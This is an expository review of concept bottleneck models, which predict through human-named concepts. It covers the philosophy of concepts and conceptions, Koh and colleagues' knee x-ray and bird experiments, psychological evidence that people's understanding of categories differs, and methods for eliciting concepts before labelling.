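# Variation in Human Concepts and the Use of Fixed Concept Sets in Interpretable Models

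## Concept bottleneck models and what they assume about shared concepts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that makes its prediction in two stages. Given a photograph of a bird, it first predicts a list of named properties ("has a long beak", "has red wings"), then predicts the species from those predictions alone. An ordinary neural network goes from pixels to species through thousands of unnamed internal numbers, whereas a CBM passes everything through a short layer in which each number has a name. A person can therefore see which properties the answer is based on, overwrite a number that looks wrong, and see how the answer changes.

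The named properties are the model's concepts, and the list of them is its concept set. The set is usually fixed, so the same names are used for every input and every user. Some people choose the names, others label training examples with them, and others read and correct the output. The design assumes that all of these people mean roughly the same thing by "long beak".

### Concepts and conceptions

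Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives three main candidates: mental representations, abilities (such as telling cats from non-cats), and abstract objects, roughly the meanings of words. All three camps could accept a loose definition of a concept as what a word such as "penguin" or "arthritis" stands for in thought. In a model, a concept is a named property that the builders expect people to recognise.

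A conception is one person's understanding of a concept. In *On the explanatory value of the concept-conception distinction*, Lalumera (2013) describes the intuition that one concept can have many conceptions, and that a conception can be wrong and be corrected. Her opening example, from John Rawls, is that people who disagree about which principles are just still share the concept of justice, because their principles all serve to assign rights and duties.

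The best-known argument that concepts are public in this way comes from *Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979). Burge imagined a patient who knows a good deal about his arthritis and then tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of joints, and the patient accepts the correction rather than saying that he was using the word in his own sense. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body, history and inner experience, in a community where doctors also apply "arthritis" to ailments outside the joints. There the man's use of the word is correct, and Burge concludes that his thoughts are not about arthritis. Since only the community differs, part of what the man thinks must depend on the people around him. Rey (1998), in *Concepts*, describes the wider family of views that followed, which hold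 that people share a concept partly because they defer to the same experts.

If Burge is right, a label can be mistaken even when the labeller applied her own understanding faithfully, because the standard lies outside her. This would help justify a fixed concept set. But a CBM trains on labellers' answers, which come from their own conceptions and may not match the public standard. Durstewitz (2026) argues in *Concept Representations in Vector Space* that even if concepts exist independently of minds, each person holds a private understanding that may be partial or mistaken and that still shapes behaviour. Philosophers who defend stable public concepts do not deny this. *Concepts versus conceptions (again)* (2010) accepts that people's conceptions vary widely and locates the stability in the concepts themselves.

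The extension of a concept is the set of things it applies to, and its intension is the set of properties that a person takes to characterise those things. Hampton and Passanisi's *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions* gives the example of a banana, which belongs to the extension of "fruit" because it has enough of the features in the intension of "fruit". In logic the intension determines the extension, but in psychology both terms refer to what people report, and those reports can be inconsistent. *Investigating Individual Differences in Concepts* (Hampton, 2020) cites a survey in which many scientists who study behaviour gave a definition of "behaviour" that contradicted their own judgments about which examples count. It also reviews evidence that people's judgments about everyday categories differ in stable, personal ways.

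This distinction matters in practice for a CBM because a concept's name gives users a hint about its intension, while the training labels fix only its extension, example by example. Two labellers can agree on every photograph in a batch and then disagree on the next species because one judges "long beak" against the bird's head and the other against its body.

### How the model works

Early bottleneck models recognised faces and animals around 2009, but became less common as researchers turned to neural networks trained directly from input to answer. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea in the form researchers use now. They resize one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, and add a training penalty that pushes each unit to match its named concept.

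In a concept bottleneck model, the concept predictor *g* turns an input *x*, such as an x-ray, into *k* concept scores, and the answer predictor *f* turns those scores into an answer, f(g(x)). Because *f* receives only the scores, *x* can affect the answer only through them. Each input also has a correct answer *y* and a list *c* of *k* concept labels that people gave it. Koh and colleagues measure task accuracy, which is how well f(g(x)) matches *y*, separately from concept accuracy, which is how well g(x) matches *c*.

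Training needs two losses, which are measures of error to make small. L_C compares the concept scores with the human labels, added up over the *k* concepts, and L_Y compares the predicted answer with the true one. Koh and colleagues combined them in three ways, with each sum running over the training examples:

- Independent training fits *g* by minimising Σ L_C(g(x), c) and, separately, fits *f* by minimising Σ L_Y(f(c), y). Here *f* learns from the human labels and meets the scores from *g* only at test time.
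- Sequential training fits *g* in the same way, then holds it still and fits *f* on its output, minimising Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint training fits both at once, minimising Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)], where the positive number λ sets how much the concepts count against the answer.

The joint model approaches an ordinary network with no concepts as λ shrinks towards zero, and the sequential model as λ grows very large. The training method affects what the concept names mean. An independent *f* learns how the labellers' concept relates to the answer, whereas a joint *g* may shift each concept towards whatever version best predicts the answer, even though its name stays the same.

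When the concepts are yes-or-no properties, sequential and joint models pass *f* a graded score instead of a yes or no. Graded scores can carry information about the answer that the concepts' names do not express, which is called leakage.

### The x-ray and bird experiments

Koh and colleagues tested the three schemes on two tasks. The first was to grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis from 36,369 x-ray observations of 4,172 patients, using the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard radiological scale that they reduced to four levels (0 to 3). The concepts were ten clinical findings: narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides of the knee, and bone spurs and sclerosis (hardened bone) at four sites each. The second task was to distinguish 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs. Its concepts were 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, which were assigned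 to each species as a whole by majority vote.

The table gives their errors on held-out data, with two standard deviations over repeated training runs. RMSE (root-mean-square error) is the typical size of an error, measured in grade points for the severity grade and in standard deviations of each concept for the knee concepts. The standard model has no concept layer, so its concept errors come from a linear probe, a simple predictor fitted to the network's internal activations after training.

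| Training | Knee grade (RMSE) | Species (share wrong) | Knee concepts (RMSE) | Bird concepts (share wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 0.240 ± 0.012 | 0.529 ± 0.004 | 0.034 ± 0.002 |
| Sequential | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.243 ± 0.006 | 0.527 ± 0.004 | 0.034 ± 0.002 |
| Joint | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.199 ± 0.006 | 0.543 ± 0.014 | 0.031 ± 0.000 |
| Standard model | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 0.175 ± 0.008 | 0.680 ± 0.038 (probe) | 0.093 ± 0.004 (probe) |

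The bottleneck did not reduce performance on the knee task, where the sequential and joint models did slightly better than the standard one. On the bird task, it lowered accuracy by two to seven percentage points, with the smallest drop for the joint model, which had the most freedom to reshape its concepts. On the knee task, a sequential CBM trained on about a quarter of the examples matched the standard model trained on all of them.

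The bird figures deserve more suspicion than the knee figures because every photograph of a species carries the same concept labels, so a model that has recognised the species can get every concept right without looking for any of them. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (CUB is the bird dataset), Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) gave classifiers no image, only the attributes that a person had marked in each photograph. The best classifier named the species correctly 37.5% of the time, whereas the reported accuracy of widely used CBMs is above 70%. The attributes as people recorded them therefore cannot account for the CBMs' accuracy. This does not prove that those models predict species without detecting the concepts, since one untrained annotator marked each photograph and an image can hold finer evidence than a yes or no.

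Koh and colleagues also offer a small piece of theory on when a bottleneck should help, and it has a consequence for human disagreement that they do not draw. They take a simple linear setting with *d* input dimensions and *k* concepts, random noise of variance *s* in the concepts and of variance *t* in the answer. With plenty of data, the excess error of an independent CBM, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

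((k/d)·t + s) / (t + s).

With ten concepts and a thousand input dimensions, the bound is 0.1 if the concepts are ten times less noisy than the answer, which is a large advantage. The bound is about 0.5 if they are equally noisy, and about 0.9 if the concepts are ten times noisier, which guarantees almost no advantage. Disagreement among labellers acts as concept noise, so it can eliminate the advantage of using concepts. However, the formula assumes that this noise is random scatter around one true value, which would be false if two groups of labellers understood a concept differently.

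### Correcting the model

Predicting through concepts is useful mainly because it lets a user correct the model's concept scores. Suppose the model grades a knee as severely arthritic and gives a high score for a bone spur. The radiologist checks the x-ray and decides that the "spur" is an image artefact. She sets the score to "absent", *f* recomputes the grade from the altered list, and the severity may drop. Correcting a concept score in this way is called an intervention. It changes a value in the model and doesn't imply that the concept causes the disease. Swelling, for example, does not cause osteoarthritis, but correcting its score could still improve the grade if the two tend to occur together.

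On the bird task, the user's "yes" or "no" must be converted to a graded score, because *f* takes graded scores as input in the sequential and joint models. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of that concept's training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no", a choice they call ad hoc.

Koh and colleagues simulated the user by replacing predicted concept values with the dataset's own labels. They corrected the knee concepts in a fixed order, starting with the most helpful, and the bird attributes in randomly chosen groups of related attributes. On the knees, correcting just two concepts cut the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model gained most when all ten values were corrected, as expected given that its *f* was trained on human labels. In a joint model with λ set very low, correcting the concepts made the grade slightly worse, because the model's concept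 scores matched the named findings so poorly that the correct values were no longer useful input. Task accuracy and concept accuracy are therefore not enough to tell whether corrections will work, as Koh and colleagues note.

The simulated user always agrees with the labeller. Koh and colleagues call their bird results "optimistic" because they assume that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same attributes. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports results on a synthetic benchmark where corrections can be wrong. In one configuration of a task about robots, a CBM reached 84.5% accuracy without corrections and 92.0% after a perfect source corrected every uncertain concept. With an imperfect "expert" as the source, accuracy was 88.6% after at most one correction but only 86.0% after all of them. When a language model made all the corrections, accuracy fell to 83.6%,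 lower than with no corrections.

### What a fixed set takes for granted

The design rests on four assumptions, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. Shared meaning: the people who label the data and the people who use the model mean the same by each name.
2. Coverage: the concept set contains what the task requires.
3. Tracking: each score follows the concept it names, on the evidence that a person would look at.
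4. Stability: the names keep their meaning when the model moves to other places, people or times.

The assumption of shared meaning is the easiest to overlook, because no accuracy figure measures it. Concept accuracy compares the model with its labellers, so if users understand a concept differently, a model can reproduce the labels perfectly and still mislead every user. Koh and colleagues note that, for the same species, some online workers recorded a red belly and others a rufous (reddish-brown) one. A birder who distinguishes those colours will "correct" a score that was right by the labellers' definition. The assumption can be tested before any training through elicitation, meaning any procedure that gets people to reveal their concepts, such as rating examples or listing features. If people agree with themselves over time much better than they agree with one another, the next step is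 to estimate how many versions of the concept they hold. A trial with real users then checks the finished model.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) takes its concepts from units inside a trained network, names them, and then labels each concept as present or absent in about a thousand images. With automatic naming, the user still has to understand each name the way those labels apply it.

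A concept set can also have gaps that are easy to miss. The knee data came with eighteen clinical findings besides the grade, and Koh and colleagues dropped eight of them, including cysts and calcium deposits in the cartilage, because at least 95% of the training x-rays showed none. Keeping them had lowered the accuracy of the grade. Dropping them made sense for prediction, but a radiologist who notices a cyst has no score to correct. One remedy is a side channel that carries information from the input straight to the answer. This restores accuracy but undermines interventions, since the channel may already contain the concept that the user is trying to change. Another remedy is a much longer list of concepts. *AnyBottle* (2026) criticises the large, static vocabularies of CBMs that do without human annotation for containing more concepts than any one prediction needs and being harder to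 inspect. A completeness check measures how much of the task the concepts can support on their own, as the 37.5% figure does for the birds.

An intervention is meaningful only if the concept score tracks the concept it is named for. Saralajew and colleagues describe how this can fail. If the score for "curved beak" responds to cues about the whole species, *f* learns to use it as evidence of species, and a user who inspects the beak and changes the score gives *f* information about something other than the beak. High concept accuracy on held-out data does little to rule this out, because that data can contain the same accidental correlations. Leakage probes test whether the score tracks the concept, as do experiments that cover the relevant part of the image to see whether the score changes.

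One experiment gives encouraging evidence about stability when the images change, but it doesn't test what happens when the users change. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training and reshuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard model's species error was then 62.7%, compared with 48% to 50% for the CBMs. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so it had appeared against many backgrounds in training and was less tied to any one of them. Even so, concept errors roughly doubled, from about 3% to 7%. The labels and what people meant by them stayed the same, whereas both the x-rays and the people reading them change when a model moves to another hospital. Testing for that requires eliciting the concepts again from the new users and rechecking the scores on data those users have labelled.

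### Why one would still want a fixed set

Variation between people is not by itself a reason to reject a common list of concepts, and much of a CBM's value depends on having one. An auditor can measure how often a model wrongly reported joint space narrowing last year only if the phrase referred to the same finding all year. Two models can be compared concept by concept only if they share the concepts. Corrections also depend on shared concepts, for a reason philosophers capture in the Publicity Constraint. As Hampton explains it, two people who attach different concepts to a word cannot have a real dispute of fact that depends on that word, because they are talking past each other. Similarly, a radiologist who overrides a concept score is disputing the labels the model was trained on, which is possible only if the radiologist uses the term for the same finding as the labels do.

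Some professions already have a shared list of concepts. Koh and colleagues expect CBMs to do best in fields like medicine, where standard concepts often define the task itself. The findings in their knee model, for example, are among those radiologists use to assign the grade. Such fields also have ways of settling disagreement. Two expert readers graded each knee x-ray, and a third reviewed it when they differed in certain ways. If the third agreed with neither, all three met to reach a consensus. Joint space narrowing went through a similar process, but a single reader judged each of the other findings. The agreement in those labels comes partly from the profession's procedures, and a CBM can inherit it. As with Burge's patient, someone has the standing to say what the word covers, and the others accept the correction.

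Other words have no experts to settle their meaning. Lalumera would let experts fix concepts where there are experts, but she sets apart the terms that the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested, such as "art", "democracy" and "social justice". People who disagree about these terms disagree about which standard to adopt, and no outside criterion settles the dispute. Builders who included such a term in a fixed concept set would be taking a side, whether or not they noticed. Bird attributes fall somewhere in between, because birders have settled terms for plumage but the labels came from online workers who were not birders. For tasks without an agreed set of concepts, Koh and colleagues suggest learning the concepts by questioning people, as researchers on an earlier project did when they asked online workers what distinguished one example from another. A builder who does this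 has to decide whose answers to use, and the decision matters more the more those answers differ.

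## Where people's concepts differ and where they agree

Someone building an interpretable model can predict much of the disagreement about concepts before collecting any labels. Since the 1970s, psychologists and linguists have asked people to name, sort, rate and define everyday things, and have repeatedly found that people agree about typical examples of a category and disagree about the rest. Some of this disagreement reflects indecision, and the same person may answer differently when asked again. The remaining disagreement is stable. For example, someone who counts chess as a sport today will probably still do so next month, and still disagree with a colleague who doesn't.

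### Typical cases and borderline cases

In an experiment published in 1973, the linguist William Labov showed people pictures of vessels, some of them hard to classify, and asked them to name each one. He used the answers to work out a mathematical definition of "cup", as Improbable Research's *Is it a Mug or Cup?* (2017) recounts. People switched from "cup" to "bowl" as the vessel's relative diameter grew, and they were more likely to say "bowl" when it held food, according to the teaching notes in Université Sorbonne Nouvelle's *Sémantique distributionnelle*. The width at which a cup becomes a bowl therefore depends on what the vessel holds. A labeller who sees a cropped picture of a vessel and a user who sees it full of soup may name it differently even if they understand both words the same way.

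McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, looked for such borderline cases across many categories. Thirty Princeton students decided whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category (is an apple a fruit?), then decided again a month later. Another 24 students rated each item's typicality, or how good an example of the category it is. The first group agreed with one another and with their own earlier answers about very typical items, such as a chair as furniture, and unrelated ones, such as a cucumber as furniture. They disagreed about items in between, such as bookends, and often changed their minds. Even a fairly typical item could divide them. In one category, only 2% to 3% of answers went against the majority for items with typicality scores between 9.2 and 9.5 out of 10, but for an item that scored 8.04, 53% of answers were no and 47% were yes.

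The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* describes similar results from the psychologist James Hampton. His participants barely accepted sinks as kitchen utensils and seaweed as a vegetable, and barely rejected sponges as kitchen utensils and tomatoes as vegetables. The items ranged from members to nonmembers with no obvious break.

Typicality ratings are therefore an easy way to predict where people will disagree. When Hampton reanalysed the Princeton data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, he found that the chance of a "yes" was strongly related to typicality by a threshold curve, though with systematic deviations. Some of these came from unfamiliar items and from items that people associate with a category for other reasons. In *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, Hampton (2024) also points out that people rate whales as more typical of fish than their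 votes on membership would suggest, and seahorses as less typical. On his account, people defer to biologists about what is a fish but judge typicality by resemblance.

Hampton and his colleagues found that people were no more consistent in deciding whether something was a clear member of a category than in deciding whether it was a member at all. Separating clear answers from uncertain ones did make people more consistent when they judged general-knowledge statements. For categories, the boundary around the clear cases seems to be as vague as the boundary of the category itself, so asking labellers to mark only the clear members may not avoid borderline cases.

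Labellers are also more likely to agree on typical cases when they give yes-or-no labels than when they give graded ones. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (2025), Liu, Marjieh and colleagues had 253 people adjust cartoon faces one feature at a time, passing each face from person to person, to make it look as happy, sad or ambiguous as possible. Another 684 people then rated 1,028 of the faces on six sliders, one per emotion. Raters disagreed most about whether a face was positive or negative when it was ambiguous. The average distance between two raters was 0.88 for ambiguous faces, 0.72 for happy faces and 0.71 for sad ones. But ratings of how happy a face looked varied more for happy faces than for ambiguous ones. Liu and colleagues had standardised each person's ratings, so this wasn't simply because some people used more of the slider. A builder who asks labellers for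 degrees may therefore find that they disagree about typical cases, even where almost all of them would give the same yes-or-no answer.

### Agreement with oneself and with others

Researchers need to collect labels from the same people more than once to tell whether two of them disagree because they understand a word differently or because one was unsure. In 1987 Lawrence Barsalou reported experiments in which students judged how typical various items were of their categories, then judged them again later. According to Hampton's 2020 review, the correlation between a student's first and second judgments (1 means a perfect match, 0 no relation) fell during the first 24 hours and then levelled off at around 0.8. The average correlation between two different students was only 0.3 to 0.6.

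Francis Bellezza had found the same gap in 1984 by having people produce their own answers twice, a week apart. When they listed examples of a category, the correlation was 0.69 within a person and 0.44 between people. For definitions, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.22. Both definition figures are probably too low, because Bellezza broke the definitions into separate statements and counted only exact matches. Durstewitz and Buehler note that this method misses synonyms and partly overlapping ideas.

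A simple model shows what the gap means. Suppose that a judgment is the sum of a part that everyone shares, a part that is peculiar to the person but stable, and a part that changes from one occasion to the next, with variances *S*, *P* and *E*. Then

- correlation between two people = S / (S + P + E)
- correlation between one person's two attempts = (S + P) / (S + P + E)

The difference between the two correlations is the stable personal share. The table gives this share for the figures above and for an experiment Hampton and Passanisi ran with students in Sicily.

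| Task | Same person twice | Two people | Shared | Personal and stable | Changes between occasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating typicality (Barsalou) | 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 30–60% | 20–50% | 20% |
| Listing examples (Bellezza) | 0.69 | 0.44 | 44% | 25% | 31% |
| Giving definitions (Bellezza) | 0.48 | 0.22 | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Rating typicality (Sicilian students) | 0.62 | 0.37 | 37% | 25% | 38% |
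| Rating the importance of features (Sicilian students) | 0.60 | 0.32 | 32% | 28% | 40% |

The percentages are rough, and the personal share may include habits of answering as well as differences in meaning. Leniency alone cannot explain it, at least in the rating tasks, because scoring everything one point higher does not change a person's correlations. The Sicilian figures also understate agreement on ordinary material, since Hampton and Passanisi chose examples of middling typicality. Even so, the stable personal share is about a quarter in four of the five rows. Retest consistency also limits how much agreement to expect between people. Since people's ratings correlate with their own earlier ratings at only 0.62, we should not expect two people's ratings to correlate at 0.9.

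Averaging hides all of this. If two people's ratings correlate at *r* on average, the reliability of the mean of *n* people's ratings is

n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r).

With 20 people and an *r* of 0.37, this comes to 0.92. Hampton and Passanisi found reliabilities between 0.89 and 0.96 for typicality in every category except science. A reliability above 0.9 for averaged concept labels therefore means that another group of similar people would give similar averages. But each user will read the model's concepts with their own understanding of the words. Labellers are also unlikely to point out these differences, because people tend to assume that others share their understanding, a bias that Marti and colleagues documented in 2023.

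Personal text and brain recordings also show individual differences. Johns (2024) modeled word meaning separately for many Reddit users, based on which words occurred together in each user's posts, and found little alignment between users. Durstewitz and Buehler, who review this work, object that people choose which communities to post in and adapt their language to them. Someone who uses "model" mostly in a fashion forum may understand the word just as an engineer does. Visconti di Oleggio Castello and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by recording brain activity. Patterns specific to one person explained over 30% of the variance in that person's recordings but less than 2% in other people's. This gap is much larger than in any of the rating tasks, but two people's brains could respond differently to "penguin" even if both people label every photograph of a penguin alike. For a concept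 set, the rating and sorting results are therefore more direct evidence.

### Which concepts to expect trouble from

People disagree more about abstract words than concrete ones. Wang and Bi (2021) found large differences between people in how they represent word meanings, especially for abstract words such as "relationship" and "scenery". Their brain data also showed qualitatively different representations of the same concept in different people. Abstract words probably vary more because people learn a word like "relationship" largely from what others say, whereas they learn "banana" from bananas, which are much the same for everyone. Social concepts may vary the most, since they accounted for a disproportionate share of the differences between people in the recordings by Visconti di Oleggio Castello and colleagues. In a model that rates photographs of streets, the concept "has street lamps"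 should therefore cause far less disagreement than "feels welcoming".

How much people agree on a concept also depends on its taxonomic level. Psychologists distinguish broad categories such as "fruit", everyday ones such as "apple", which they call the basic level, and narrow ones such as "Granny Smith". Bellezza's participants agreed more on definitions at the basic level than on definitions of broad categories. In a 2022 study by Zhuang and Lingnau, people's lists of features were also more alike at the basic level than at either of the others. Splitting a broad concept into basic-level ones should therefore raise agreement, but splitting those further may lower it.

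Most of this evidence concerns nouns for kinds of thing, but many concepts in bottleneck models are properties, such as "long beak". Properties have no basic level in the same sense, so the taxonomic findings apply poorly to them. The findings on borderline cases probably apply better, since Hampton compares the vagueness of "fruit" to that of "tall" and "bald".

People also categorize manufactured things and living things differently. Hampton describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues changed the features of an imagined building step by step from a church's to an art gallery's. As people became less likely to call it a church, they became more likely to call it a gallery, and the two probabilities added up to about one. When the researchers mixed the features of two animals instead, people were reluctant to put the creature in either category. A labelling form that makes people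 choose one of two species will not record this reluctance.

Training makes people's concepts more alike where their profession has agreed on its terms. Hampton proposes that each concept has one of three authorities: the physical and social world as experts describe it, the usage of a language community, or one person's own experience. Experts can change a concept of the first kind with a single decision, as the International Astronomical Union did when it voted in 2006 to reclassify Pluto as a dwarf planet. Training helps less where the experts themselves have not agreed. Hampton notes that psychiatry, for example, is still a long way from an agreed taxonomy of mental disorders.

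Lay users may not share the concepts that experts agree on. Hampton observes that people use even medical and biological terms in conversation without deferring to their technical meanings, and that many psychology undergraduates seem to think spiders are insects. He also cites Thorne and colleagues (2021), who asked people to rate how well they understood 40 concepts in each of several domains. Ratings were higher for concepts such as "sneeze" and "banana" than for less familiar ones such as "colitis" and "pomegranate". A concept set that works for gastroenterologists may therefore fail for their patients, who recognise the words but know much less about what they refer to.

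Concepts also vary with language and culture. French has two words, *chaise* and *fauteuil*, for what English calls a chair, and "pants" are underwear in Britain and trousers in the United States. Labels from one country can be wrong in another even if every labeller was careful. Differences within a single language are harder to foresee. Durstewitz argues that people with different experiences should understand the relevant concepts differently, and asks whether people with similar news diets have similar understandings of the concepts central to public debate. According to Hampton, one way this could happen is that people learn about social groups they rarely meet from other people's opinions, the press and social media. Both are reasons to expect political outlook to affect how people understand a concept such as "extremist" or "fair", but neither shows how much. A builder whose concept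 set includes such words should recruit labellers from across the political range and compare their answers.

### Why agreeing on a definition is not enough

When labellers disagree, the natural response is to write a definition and get everyone to accept it. This assumes that people's extensions (the examples they accept) follow from their intensions (the features they think matter). If so, two people who both think that skill matters more to sport than exertion does should both lean towards counting darts as a sport.

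Hampton and Passanisi tested the assumption on six categories: insects, fish, vegetables, tools, sports and science. For each category, the Sicilian students rated twelve examples for typicality and twelve features for importance, on scales from 1 to 7, and repeated the ratings two weeks later. Removing students who seemed inattentive or seemed to have copied from one another left 20 students, or 190 pairs. For each pair, Hampton and Passanisi calculated how similar the two students' typicality ratings were and how similar their importance ratings were. They then checked whether pairs with more similar typicality ratings also had more similar importance ratings.

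The two kinds of similarity were barely correlated, averaging 0.07. That is no higher than the correlation between similarities on unrelated categories, such as fish and sports, which averaged 0.09. Some pairs of students are slightly alike on everything, perhaps because both took the task seriously or read the instructions in the same way.

Random answering does not explain this null result. Pairs who gave similar typicality ratings in the first session tended to do so again in the second (a correlation of 0.28), and the same was true of importance ratings (0.33). With measures that noisy, even a perfect link between intension and extension would have produced a correlation of only about 0.47, and the observed 0.07 is far below that. Nor does the choice of features explain it, since across a wider range of examples, the number of these features that an item had correlated at 0.80 with its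 average typicality. Four further samples gave the same result. So although features predict which examples a group finds typical, differences in how individuals rated the features did not predict differences in how they rated the examples.

However, Hampton's 2020 review reports two further studies in which the correspondence did appear under certain conditions. Durstewitz and Buehler collected definitions from 125 people and used them to predict the same people's judgments about examples. The predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and a ceiling of 89% set by people's own consistency. A person's definition therefore helps predict that person's judgments, although someone else's definition of the same word might have predicted them nearly as well.

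A team that has agreed on a definition has thus tested only its members' intensions. Five labellers who accept "many objects out of place" as the definition of a cluttered room may still sort the same photographs differently, and they can't tell from the definition which photographs they will disagree on. To find out, the team can have them separately label the same set of photographs, including many borderline rooms, and compare the results. The team's confidence in its definition is a poor guide. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) found that people too readily believe that ordinary category words have clear definitions. When Hampton interviewed people at length about eight such words, he found that only half had any feature that every member must have, and the interviewees could not tell which features those were.

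These results may not apply to definitions that list exactly which conditions must be met, as legal definitions do. Hampton and Passanisi asked how important various features were, which leaves each person to weigh them, whereas a list of required conditions removes the weighing. Hampton recalls serving on a jury in a case of receiving stolen goods, where the judge listed three conditions: the accused had the property, it had previously been stolen, and the accused knew this. The jurors had to be sure of all three and of nothing else. Defining a "long beak" as one "longer than the head" also removes the weighing, and so produces agreement among labellers, provided that they agree on where the beak begins. However, users who have not read the definition will go on judging beaks in their own way.

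### Three explanations of the disagreement

Researchers have offered three explanations for these results, and a model builder needs to know which is right because the remedy depends on it.

The first explanation is that people have stable concepts of their own. Hampton uses the term "idio-prototype" for one person's lasting idea of what a typical bird or sport is like. If he is right, people's ratings should match their own ratings from weeks earlier better than they match other people's, and two people who see a category alike should continue to do so. Both predictions held in Sicily. How closely two people agreed on a category also predicted their later agreement on that category much better than their agreement on other categories. Verheyen and Storms (2013) found further support. In five of the eight categories they studied, their model fitted better when it divided people into two or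 more groups, each with its own ordering of the items. One group counted darts, chess and billiards as sports about 80% of the time but hiking only 40%, and another group did the reverse. This account does not easily explain the missing link between people's ratings of features and their ratings of examples, since a single stored concept of sport should shape both. Hampton and Passanisi conclude that people draw on different mental resources for the two tasks, so a person may have a stable view of which sports are typical and a separate stable view of what makes something a sport.

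Every row of the table above contradicts the idea that people share one concept and differ only through noise, because a person's second set of answers would then be no closer to her own first set than to anybody else's. But people could rank the items in the same order and draw the line at different points, so that a strict labeller rejects borderline sports that a lenient one accepts. One ordering plus personal strictness was enough to explain the answers in the three categories that Verheyen and Storms did not need to split. Noise still accounts for 20% to 52% of the variation in the table.

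On the last account, people have no fixed concept to express. Daniel Casasanto and Gary Lupyan have argued that people assemble every concept afresh from what they know and what the situation requires. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) takes a similar view and gives the example of a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The designer thinks of bright colours and cartoons, while the client is thinking of bold shapes and very little text. On this account, a person's answers should be consistent when the situation repeats and shift when it changes.

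Some results fit this view. Labov's participants moved the boundary between cup and bowl when food appeared in the vessel. Hampton found that 54% of people agreed that a lift is a vehicle, but 82% of another group agreed that it is "a machine that is also a vehicle". In the same series, 80% of one group called a desk lamp furniture, while 74% of another called it a household appliance that is not furniture. If the two groups were alike, at least 54% of people would have agreed with both statements, which contradict each other. Barsalou found that people's agreement with their own earlier answers drops over the first day. This also fits, since answers given close together share more of their context, but people may simply have remembered their earlier answers.

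Retesting people under constant conditions cannot show whether they look up a stored concept or build it anew each time. Someone who rebuilds the concept "sport" from the same memories, in response to the same printed list, will give much the same answers as someone who looks up a stored one. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to change the setting between the two sessions and see whether people's new answers still resembled their own earlier answers more than those of other people in the new setting.

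A model builder can act on the difference without waiting for that experiment. Collecting more labels per example averages out noise, but when people consistently differ, it only lets the larger group outvote the smaller, so those labels have to stay linked to the people who gave them. If judgments shift with the situation, labellers should see each example in the setting where users will meet it. For example, if users will see a bowl with soup in it, labellers should too.

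## Choosing a method for eliciting concepts

The task a team gives its participants determines which part of a concept they reveal. Asking whether darts is a sport reveals part of the concept's extension, while asking what makes an activity a sport reveals part of its intension. Individuals' answers to these two questions were barely related in Hampton and Passanisi's data, so a team cannot use one in place of the other. Asking how similar darts and archery are reveals how the items in a field relate to one another, but not where any category ends.

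### Questions about one concept

The simplest procedure is to show participants a list of items and ask whether each belongs to the category, or how typical of it each one is. Every person gives one answer per item, so a team can compare two people by counting matching answers or correlating their ratings. Labelling images for a CBM is also a membership task, so this method comes closest to what the labellers will do. Ratings record how close each decision was, which yes-or-no answers don't, but some people often use the ends of the scale and others stay near the middle, so the analyst has to rescale each person's ratings before comparing them.

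People can also rate properties, and most concepts in a CBM are properties. Huynh (2026), in *Consistency Without Alignment*, needed properties of everyday objects that raters judged alike, and screened them by dividing the typical spread of different people's ratings of one object by the spread between objects. A ratio above 1 means that raters differ more about the same object than the objects differ from one another. The ratio was 0.379 for "manmade" and 0.409 for size, but 1.14 for "pleasant", 1.62 for "precious" and 3.53 for arousal (how exciting an object is). A team can compute this ratio from a small pilot before adding a property to the concept set. The ratio doesn't distinguish lasting disagreement between people from wavering in each person's ratings, so telling them apart requires a second session with the same people.

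Feature listing is a way to study a concept's intension. Participants see a word and write down what is true of the thing it names, and researchers pool the answers into one list. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) draws on Dutch-language data in which 1,003 people each listed ten features for six to ten words, producing about 2,600 features for 295 animals and artefacts. Four raters then marked whether each feature was true of each item, a step called feature verification.

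Verification matters because people leave obvious features out of their lists. Few people who describe a cobra mention that it has eyes, but this doesn't mean they think it has none. Suresh and colleagues ran the same two steps on the language model GPT-3, and their counts give an idea of how much lists can omit. The model's lists for 30 items contained 580 different features and covered 786 of the 17,400 possible item-feature pairs. Prompting it about every pair produced 7,845 yes answers. Some of those answers may be wrong, but much of the tenfold increase probably comes from features shared by too many items to be distinctive.

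Feature words are also concepts that people may understand differently, so feature listing moves the problem of shared meaning to a new set of words. If one person lists "dangerous" for a crocodile and another lists it for a chisel, they are naming different properties, and the researcher coding the answers has to decide whether to count them as the same feature. Suresh and colleagues split "has a long neck" into two features, "has neck" and "has long neck", and left synonyms separate. Each such decision makes some items look more alike. If some people list the features and others verify them, the resulting table also doesn't describe any one person's concepts. To compare individuals, researchers have to ask every participant to verify the same list.

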